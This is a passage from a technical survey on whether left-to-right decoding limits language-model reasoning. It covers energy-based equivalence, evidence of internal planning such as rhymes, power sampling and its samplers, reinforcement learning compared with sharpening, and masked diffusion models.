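Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that a next-token model can be converted exactly into an energy-based model, which scores complete texts, and vice versa. This requires that texts have a maximum length and that the scoring functions can take any form. The equivalence holds even though an energy-based model seems better suited to looking ahead.

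Let R(x) be the score of a complete text. Its probability is

P(x) = exp R(x) / Σ exp R(x′)

where the sum runs over all texts. Divide the score into one part per token, and write r(s, y) for the part that token y earns after the prefix s. This loses no generality, since the last token can carry the whole score.

To find the probability of y after s, add up exp R over all the texts that begin with s and then y. The scores of the tokens in s are the same for every choice of y, so they cancel. What remains is exp r(s, y) times a sum over all the ways of finishing the text. Write V(s) for the logarithm of such a sum, starting from the prefix s. The next-token score, or logit, is then

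q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y)

with the second sum running over the possible next tokens. The softmax of these logits gives the correct next-token probabilities. For the end marker, q is just r, because nothing follows it.

In this example, every text has exactly two tokens, each c or d, so the end marker can be ignored. The first token scores 1 if it is c and 0 if it is d. The second token scores 2 if it is c and the first is d, and 0 otherwise.

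| Text | Total score R | exp R | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| cd | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| dc | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| dd | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

After c, both continuations score 0, so V(c) = log(1 + 1) = 0.69. After d, they score 2 and 0, so V(d) = log(7.39 + 1) = 2.13. The logits for the first token are therefore 1 + 0.69 = 1.69 for c and 0 + 2.13 = 2.13 for d, which give c a probability of 0.39 and d a probability of 0.61. The probability for c matches the combined probability of the two texts in the table that begin with c. A model that used only the immediate scores would give c a probability of 0.73. Subtracting V from each logit recovers the original scores.

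The formula for q is a case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. In the ordinary Bellman equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. The soft version replaces the value of the best continuation with the logarithm of a sum over all continuations, so several good continuations give a higher value than just one. This is why V(c) is 0.69 although neither continuation scores above 0.

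With a vocabulary of N tokens and texts of length T, converting logits into whole-text scores takes a number of operations proportional to N · T. The reverse conversion takes far more, about Nᵀ, because V depends on every possible continuation. Training on examples avoids the explicit conversion. Blondel and colleagues show that next-token training and whole-text training have the same minimum loss and the same best distribution if the functions are unrestricted. In their experiments with vocabularies and texts small enough for exact calculation, a causal transformer also reached the same loss as an energy-based transformer that could see the whole text.

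Blondel and colleagues conclude that the planning failures Bachmann and Nagarajan found come from the difficulty of minimizing the objective, not from the objective itself. This fits the path-star results, but in practice the network still has to estimate V from the prefix alone. They acknowledge that they have not compared how hard this is with how hard it is to learn to score a finished text.

For an imperfect model, they prove a bound on the divergence from the energy-based distribution:

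D ≤ 2T · max |q* − q|

Here q* is the exact logit, q is the model's logit, and the maximum is over every context and token. If no logit is off by more than ε, V is also off by at most ε, so each token's log-probability is off by at most 2ε. A sequence has at most T tokens, so its total log-probability is off by at most 2Tε.

The bound holds for the divergence in either direction, but it can be very loose. For example, the earlier model that gives heads a probability of 0.57 when the coin is fair has logits that are off by at least 0.14. The bound for 1,000 tosses is therefore about 280 nats, while the true divergence is about 10. Blondel and colleagues also cite a theorem that some causal transformer can make the largest error as small as one likes. That transformer's internal vectors must grow with the vocabulary, but real models use vectors much smaller than their vocabularies.

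### What training rewards

A 2024 online dialogue considered whether goal-oriented reasoning could take place in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one set of next-token probabilities. One participant argued that training does not reward a model for writing an improbable token to make later tokens easier to predict, because under teacher forcing the next token always comes from the training text, whatever the model predicted. This holds even where the model might benefit, for example by writing down a fact before it drops out of the available context or using some tokens to work through a long addition.

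Suppose people show their working in 1% of texts and give only the answer in the other 99%. A model minimizes its loss by assigning probability 0.01 to starting with the working, even if it can answer correctly only after writing the working out.

Rewarding a model for making its own later tokens predictable would favour repetitive loops like those beam search finds. In one commenter's example, OpenAI's davinci-002 assigned 32 repetitions of "a" after "Once upon a time, there was a" more than 100,000 times the probability of an ordinary continuation.

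The argument applies to the tokens a model writes, but not to its internal activations. Later positions in a transformer can read the activations at earlier ones, so training adjusts the earlier computation to reduce later losses too. A model can therefore learn to prepare information for later predictions, even though training doesn't reward it for writing tokens that make those predictions easier.

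### Deliberate preparation or a useful by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations might contain information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it is useless for the next one. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones.

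To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained "myopic" models, in which the losses at later positions cannot adjust the computation at earlier ones. Later positions can still use whatever the earlier ones computed, so a myopic model can rely on breadcrumbs but cannot learn to pre-cache.

The first experiment used a made-up task that calls for preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number and usually has to return it. Occasionally, it must instead return the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers x. A two-layer transformer does this best by computing each sine when it receives the number. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to do so even when the sum was needed at only 1% of positions, so that about 90% of the sines were never used. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

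Preparation mattered much less in ordinary language. The table shows losses for models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture, trained on 64-token passages.

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens. Another model, which could read the ordinary model's earlier activations but did not have to prepare any of its own for later tokens, reached a loss of 3.26. Preparing for later tokens therefore made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the current one. In further training of the Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Passages of 64 tokens leave little room for long plans, so these figures may understate how much preparation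 matters in longer texts.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. Not all of this gap is due to planning, since even a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a word and copies what followed it needs one layer to prepare information for another. The myopic models learned parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones, but pre-caching helped the ordinary models track how far into a story they were.

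Rofin and colleagues also identify a third source of seemingly useless features. Because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it has no immediate use. Parameter sharing and pre-caching together explained why a model trained on the board game Othello represented squares that had no effect on the next legal move. The model represented these squares less accurately than the squares that did affect it.

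Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 2B. For each of many internal features, they compared how much removing it changed the next prediction with how much it changed later ones. The features that mattered most for later predictions often concerned code or formal structure. But they contributed less than other features to a simple predictor of tokens up to five places ahead. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that such lookahead comes mainly from breadcrumbs. The result is an average over many features, though, so a model could still plan in particular situations.

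### Rhymes chosen in advance

Rhyming verse is one such situation, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the end of the line before. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also inserted features for an unrelated word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some.

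Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this planning only if there is evidence that both the rhyme and the wording before it changed. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write the words that lead up to it. After "The capital of Texas", a representation of "Austin" may cause the model to write "Austin" later, but this is not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next in any case.

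They tested this in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Removing its features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them in cases where models had failed greatly improved the results. In a similar task, some smaller models worked out that one dog was left but didn't use that number to choose the earlier verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

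Planning over a whole line of verse was much weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with an exact rhyme. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which shows forward planning. But the words before the rhyme fit the new sound no better than the original words did. In most couplets, the model seemed to write much of the second line first and then, near the end, retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. It occasionally planned a short phrase, such as "in the night".

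In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in two different rhymes, then added it at a single position to steer the model from one rhyme to the other. To test for backward planning, in which the intended rhyme shapes the words before it, they removed the first line and the final word and had the model supply the final word again. The new word came from the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. In question answering, steering towards a different noun also changed the choice between "a" and "an" before the noun appeared.

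The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the test by Maar and colleagues, a model's score rises even if only the last few words of a line lead up to the rhyme and the model wrote the rest without a plan. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carried the rhyme had most of their effect near the end of the line.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but this doesn't show that the models plan ahead. Changing the representation of "pain" to resemble that of "sick" may only change which word the model has to rhyme with. A model that used this word only when it reached the rhyme would respond the same way. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound to rhyme with.

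In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens in advance. The probes worked better on larger models. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The swap produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma 3 27B and almost never in the other models, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other models is clear. Replacing the outputs of five attention heads had nearly as large an effect.

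In ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that activations mostly contained information about the next few tokens when the text came from a simple grammar, but contained more information about later tokens in path-finding problems.

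Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason planning develops late, since the training text supplies "an" even if the model fails to predict it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own poor choices. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in the corresponding base models, but that comparison does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the other training those models received.

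## Whether better search or sampling improves reasoning

A decoder can look further ahead than the model it draws on, so the most direct test of whether decoding limits reasoning is to keep the model fixed, find texts to which it gives a higher joint probability, and count how many more answers are right. Searching for the most probable text is a mistake because that text is often empty or repetitive, so researchers have looked for texts with higher, but not maximal, probability.

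### The power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing answers from the power distribution, which raises every whole-text probability to a power α above 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1:

Q_α(x) = Q(x)ᵅ / Σ Q(x′)ᵅ

This is the model's own distribution when α = 1, and it concentrates on the mode as α grows. It differs from sampling at temperature 1/α, although the two are easily confused. In the toy language with the texts ab, ba and bb, they can shift probability in opposite directions.

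| Procedure | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Power 2 | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Power 4 | 75% | 12% | 12% |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 and sampling from the power distribution differ in the order in which they add and square probabilities. Two texts begin with b, each with probability 0.28. Temperature sampling adds their probabilities and then squares the sum, so the weight of b is (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314. The power distribution squares each probability before adding, so the weight of b is 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157. Only one text begins with a, so the weight of a is 0.44² = 0.194 with both methods.

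Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, isolated the difference in a single factor. After the prefix s, the power distribution gives the next token y a probability proportional to

Q(y | s)ᵅ · ζ(s, y), where ζ(s, y) = Σ Q(continuation | s, y)ᵅ

The first part is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The factor ζ equals 1 if the rest of the text is certain and shrinks as the model spreads its probability over more continuations. In the toy language, ζ is 1 for a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b, which reduces b's low-temperature weight from 0.314 to 0.157. If the score of a text is α · log Q(x), the logarithm of ζ is the quantity V from the conversion of whole-text scores into next-token scores. Calculating ζ exactly takes the same exponential amount of computation.

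Ji and colleagues use a model that must add 2 and 2 to illustrate why sampling whole texts in proportion to a power of their probability might help reasoning. The model starts by guessing with probability 0.6 and by planning with probability 0.4. A guess is right 55% of the time and a plan leads to the right answer 95% of the time, so ordinary sampling is right 71% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, which sharpens the probabilities of each token separately, the model guesses more often and is right about 74% of the time. When the probability of each whole text is raised to the fourth power instead, the model is right 86% of the time. It then plans more often than it guesses, because "plan, then answer 4" is the most probable single text.

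The example depends on the plan having only one wording. If the plan had ten equally probable wordings, each right text that begins with a plan would have a probability of 0.038, and more than 99% of samples from the power distribution would be guesses. The power distribution favours openings that lead to a few probable texts, whether or not the reasoning in those texts is careful.

### Sampling by rewriting

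Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general method for sampling from a distribution when the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1 is unknown.

1. Write a first draft. Karan and Du use the same model at temperature 1/α for all the writing.
2. Pick a position in the draft at random, keep everything before it, and write the rest again.
3. Calculate A = [Q(new)ᵅ / Q(old)ᵅ] · [R(old | new) / R(new | old)], where R(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new text when the old one is the current draft.
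4. Switch to the new text with probability A, or with certainty if A is above 1. Otherwise keep the old one.
5. Return to step 2.

The unknown constant cancels in the first ratio. The second ratio corrects for the fact that the rewriting itself produces some texts more often than others.

In the toy language with α = 2, if each round rewrites the whole text by ancestral sampling, A simplifies to Q(new) / Q(old). The algorithm then always accepts a change from ba to ab, but accepts the reverse change with probability 0.28 / 0.44 = 0.64. After many rounds, 55% of the drafts are ab.

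The number of rewriting rounds needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so Karan and Du build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and do ten rounds after each block. For an answer of average length on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

They compared the results with those of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes complete answers during training and gets a reward when an automatic check finds one correct. They trained their models with GRPO, a common version that compares several answers to the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. HumanEval consists of 164 programming tasks.

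| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power 4 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
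| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

These large gains, made without changing the model's parameters, are good evidence that ordinary sampling leaves much of a base model's ability unused. But a low temperature alone accounts for roughly 60 to 80% of the gain on MATH500. Considering whole texts adds three to eight points.

Power sampling's advantage over reinforcement learning is less impressive than the largest figures suggest. Power sampling beats the Phi model trained with reinforcement learning by 59.8 points on HumanEval, but that model was trained only on mathematics and scored lower than it had before that training. The HumanEval figures also depend heavily on the test set-up. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.8% for ordinary sampling from the same Phi model and 65.9% at a low temperature. In that set-up, Karan and Du's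 sampler, which looks ahead, scored 62.8%, slightly lower than sampling at a low temperature.

### Faster samplers

Several groups tried in 2026 to reduce the computation that power sampling requires. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. They take the eight most promising candidates, sample eight continuations of each, raise each continuation's probability to the power α − 1, and average the results for each candidate. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 and got 75.8% of answers correct. A majority vote among 16 ordinary answers got 78.9%.

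Azizi and colleagues instead write 64 texts in parallel, each with a weight that measures how well it fits the power distribution. They draw tokens at temperature 1/α, and at each step they multiply a text's weight by Σ Q(v | text so far)ᵅ, summed over the vocabulary. This sum is large when the model is confident about the next token. When a few texts hold most of the weight, the method copies those and drops the others. It scored 71.5% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for Metropolis–Hastings.

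A third approach keeps the rewriting but chooses better places to restart. If the strategy of a 1,000-token proof is set by token 20, a random restart comes early enough to change it only 2% of the time, and otherwise changes only details. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, restart where the entropy of the next token jumps, which often marks a real choice. They prove, for a simplified model of reasoning, that the number of rounds needed then depends on the number of decisions rather than the number of tokens. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, similarly concentrate the rewriting on passages where the model's predictions are uncertain and skip those where they are nearly certain. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), chains of drafts at a low power explore alternatives and occasionally swap texts with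 chains at a high power. *PreSTO* (2026) speeds up the computation by preparing likely rewrites in advance.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

All these methods would sample exactly from the power distribution if they ran forever. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) examined three of them (those of Karan and Du, Ji and colleagues, and Azizi and colleagues). They concluded that, with a realistic amount of compute, these methods simply keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest.

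This is because two rewrites of a long passage commonly differ in log-probability by tens of nats. If a rewrite drawn by ancestral sampling is 10 nats less probable than the current draft, Metropolis–Hastings accepts it with probability e⁻³⁰ at power 4 and e⁻⁵ (0.7%) at power 1.5. It nearly always rejects the rewrite at either power, so the choice of power hardly matters.

The parallel method of Azizi and colleagues has a similar problem. It started with 64 equally weighted texts, but within 64 tokens the weights became so uneven that the effective number of texts fell to about eight. By the end, the surviving texts had only six distinct beginnings. The texts' probabilities were also almost the same at powers of 1.5, 2 and 4, though a correct sampler would produce more probable texts at higher powers.

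Talwar and colleagues then tested how much of the gain they could reproduce by selection alone. Best-of-N selection generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest log-probability, either in total or per token. They also tried a variant with resampling, in which they generated 16 texts in parallel and kept and copied the four most probable every 64 tokens. This variant is close to a beam search of width four that extends each text by randomly sampled blocks of 64 tokens.

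They also trained a model to imitate the power distribution, which avoids the samplers' problems. Such a model should maximise the average of

α · log Q(x) − log P(x)

over its own texts, where P is the distribution of the model in training and Q that of the frozen original. This average is highest when P is exactly the power distribution. The model starts from low-temperature sampling, so it only has to learn the factor ζ. The table gives the results on MATH500 at power 4.

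| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Parallel power sampling | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N by total log-probability | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N by log-probability per token | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
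| Model trained on the power distribution | no usable result | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Selection with resampling nearly matches power sampling on all three models, but simpler selection doesn't always. On the base model, choosing by total log-probability was no better than a low temperature. Azizi and colleagues likewise found that the best of 64 complete answers scored 67.0%, compared with 71.5% for their own sampler. Selecting repeatedly while the text is still being written, as in beam search, seems to help. This scored seven points higher than a low temperature on the base model, but only 1.5 points higher on the version trained to follow instructions.

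Imitating the power distribution more closely had mixed results. It worked best for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 35.1% with low-temperature sampling. For Phi, it did not help on GPQA Diamond and did worse than the parallel sampler on MATH500. On the base model, training collapsed towards very short answers, which tend to be more probable. The samplers avoid this collapse because they don't sample exactly from their target distribution, much as a narrow beam avoids empty translations.

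These results weaken the claim that reasoning improves as a decoder gets closer to the power distribution, but they don't cast doubt on the gains themselves. They are also limited because the training loss measures the distance to the power distribution only up to an unknown constant, so it shows that the model moved closer but not how close it came.

### When a vote works better

Even a perfect power sampler can make the final answer worse. Suppose the right answer has three derivations with probability 0.2 each, and a wrong answer has one with probability 0.4. Under ordinary sampling, the right answer has 60% of the probability. At power 4, the wrong answer has 84%.

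Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested this with three models and three sets of problems in programming, mathematics and physics. They sampled eight answers per problem and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each answer by Q(x)³, as a power of 4 requires. Programs have no short final answer, so they measured agreement between programs by similarity. The weighted vote did worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and problem set. The worst case was a Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters on olympiad-style mathematics, where weighting lowered accuracy from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single sampled answer.

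With only eight texts, cubing the probabilities often gives nearly all the weight to one of them. A lead of 5 nats in log-probability becomes a weight ratio of e¹⁵, or more than three million. The weighted vote then works much like best-of-eight selection, so the experiment tests the selection of probable answers more than it tests the full power distribution. Yang and colleagues avoided most of the loss by weighting answers by their rank within the eight and capping each answer's weight. That version scored at most one point below the equal vote and beat it in five of the nine cases.

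### Harder problems and borrowed tokens

Power sampling succeeds mostly on problems that base models can often solve. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on AIME, the harder school competition, with Karan and Du's sampler at power 4. The table's RL-Replace column gives their results for a mixture of the base and trained models.

| Base model | Test | Greedy | Sampling | Power 4 | RL-Replace | Reinforcement learning |
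|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 25.4% | 26.3% |

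On MATH-500, power sampling gained two to four points on all three base models tested. These gains are far smaller than the 20 points or more that Karan and Du reported for Qwen models, partly because the baseline here already samples at a temperature of 0.6 and drops improbable tokens. On AIME, power sampling did not meaningfully beat greedy decoding. It also raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition from 7% to 13%.

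RL-Replace traces most of the base model's missing accuracy to a small share of its tokens. At every step, the base model and its trained counterpart read the same text. The base model samples the next token unless the two models' most probable tokens differ, in which case the decoder uses the trained model's choice. They differed at about 4% of positions. Over 120 AIME problems from four years, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. That is 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

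Four per cent amounts to about 250 tokens per response, and each one changes what the base model writes next. Responses grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the trained model's. Using the base model's own most probable token at the disagreements, after the same opening word, gave only 14.7%. The base model's uncertainty was a very good guide to where the two models' predictions differed most, but it didn't indicate which token to choose there.

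On AIME, then, the base model was limited by its probabilities at a few decisions, and sharpening cannot correct those probabilities where the model gives the wrong option the highest one. However, Zhou and colleagues report gains on the 2026 AIME, even over trained models, from restarting at uncertain tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried a related restriction, rewriting only where they expected the two models to differ, and it did not help. The two studies used different samplers, models and problem sets, and nobody has yet compared the methods under the same conditions.

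### The first two tokens

Some of the decisive tokens come at the start. In RL-Replace, every AIME response began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain by itself. A rule that imitated the trained model's habits later in the text, by inserting "Wait" at typical places, cut accuracy to 4.5%.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They used a beam search two tokens deep to find likely openings, then picked the one after which sampled answers agreed with each other most often, without using the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Starting responses with this opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised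 the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and changed the next-token probabilities after it much less.

Starting an answer with "Okay" helps because the word appears with reasoning in the training data. In the late stage of Olmo's training, "Okay" opened 83% of the artificially generated reasoning texts. When Wang and colleagues repeated part of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken", the accuracy of answers that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

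In terms of the joint distribution, the model has learned a mixture of documents, some of which reason at length and some of which just state an answer. If c is the opening,

P(correct) = Σ P(c) · P(correct | c)

Ordinary sampling reproduces the mixture of documents in the training data, including those with poor openings. A model can therefore reason badly on average because it matches that data. Choosing the right opening helps by changing which documents the model imitates, though how much it helps depends on the model and the task. Recovery was full on MATH-500 but 35% on AIME, which suggests that harder problems need more good decisions after the opening.

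### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

These experiments bear on a wider dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions the base model could already produce. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the evidence comes from comparing pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Trained models score higher with one attempt, but base models catch up when k is large.

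Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for Qwen3-4B on AIME.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| RL-Replace | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

Such a crossover is easy to produce. Suppose there are two problems, and the base model solves each in 2% of attempts, while the trained model solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Training has made the model more useful but less varied. With one attempt per problem, it solves 45% of the problems on average, compared with 2% for the base model, but with 256 attempts it solves 50%, compared with 99%.

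However, a high pass@256 is weak evidence of reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. A softmax also never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so every base model can in principle write every solution. Calling an ability "already present" therefore means that its probability is high enough to matter, and people can reasonably disagree about how high that is.

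Others have replied that training can go beyond the base model. Zhang and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who report that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve, and Yuan and colleagues (2025), who report that models learn new skills by combining old ones. RL-Replace beat the trained model by six points at 256 attempts (confidence interval 0.8 to 11), so the trained model's choices were useful for more problems than its own narrow output suggested. RL-Replace led the base model by a similar margin, but that lead could be due to chance.

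Power sampling has been used to argue that training only sharpens the model's distribution, since it raised accuracy without any training and kept more variety. In Azizi and colleagues' tests on MATH500, at least one of 16 attempts was correct on about 98% of the problems with power sampling and about 90% with the trained model. But power sampling failed on AIME, which shows that training does more there than sharpen by probability. It also adds little after training. On a DeepSeek model already trained with reinforcement learning, Ji and colleagues' sampler raised accuracy on MATH500 only from 49.2% to 50.2%. Decoding limits base models more than it limits models that have learned from rewards.

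### Why rewards help after next-token training

Power sampling and reinforcement learning aim for distributions of the same form. As shown earlier, reinforcement learning aims for a distribution proportional to Q(x) · exp(r(x) / β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty strength. Talwar and colleagues point out that setting r(x) = β(α − 1) · log Q(x) turns this into the power distribution. Power sampling therefore rewards a text for being probable, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does so for being correct. If a wrong solution is more probable than a right one, raising the power α makes the imbalance worse, but a reward for correct answers can reverse it.

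The earlier example of a model that shows its working 1% of the time, as people do, indicates why the check is so effective. If the model is right 90% of the time when it shows its working and 10% of the time when it answers at once, then each round of writing many answers and training again on the correct ones raises the odds of showing its working ninefold.

| Round | Shows its working | Accuracy |
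|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% |

In this example, the model's skill at each kind of answer stays the same, and it improves only because it more often writes the kind that works. Actual training can also improve the steps themselves, but the run by Zhang and colleagues shows the expected pattern. The median answer grew from 521 tokens to 3,917, while accuracy on the training problems rose from 7% to about 50%.

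A higher power would not reliably have the same effect because it can favour very short answers, as it did when Talwar and colleagues trained the Qwen base model.

The calculation also shows that next-token training must make a habit likely enough to appear in samples before reward can strengthen it. Zhang and colleagues' model wrote 1,024 answers per training step. A habit with a probability of 1% would appear about ten times in each step, so the reward could strengthen it at once. One with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a thousand steps, so it would probably not have appeared by step 460, the point from which they chose their model.

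## Models that do not write from left to right

Power sampling, better openings and rewards all keep the left-to-right factorisation. If that factorisation were the limit on reasoning, models without it should reason better with the same compute. Researchers have trained several kinds of these models. The models' clearest advantage is on puzzles where the order of filling in the parts matters. Many also generate text faster.

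### Masked diffusion

The most common alternative is the masked diffusion language model. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one with 8 billion parameters, called iLLaDA, by repeating these steps:

1. Take a text and draw a number t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Hide each token with probability t, independently of the others.
3. Have the network predict every hidden token from the visible tokens on both sides.
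4. Add up the log losses on the hidden tokens and divide by t, so that texts with few hidden tokens count as much as texts with many.

To write, the model starts with a block of hidden tokens and predicts all of them. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, hides the rest again, and repeats until no tokens are hidden.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that this loss equals the average loss of predicting the text one token at a time in a random order. Masked diffusion therefore still relies on the chain rule and drops only the fixed order. A perfect model that revealed one token at a time would produce the same joint distribution in any order.

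A masked model has more to learn than a left-to-right model, however. In a ten-token text, a left-to-right model predicts from ten different prefixes, while a masked model has to handle 1,023 patterns of hidden tokens. But the masked model can fill a gap using the text on both sides, which a left-to-right model cannot do directly.

### Filling in several positions at once

Masked diffusion is fast when it reveals several tokens per step, but this loses part of the joint distribution. Suppose a two-word gap contains "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. A perfect network gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. If the decoder draws the two words independently, it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. If it draws "New" first and then predicts again, "York" has a probability of 1.

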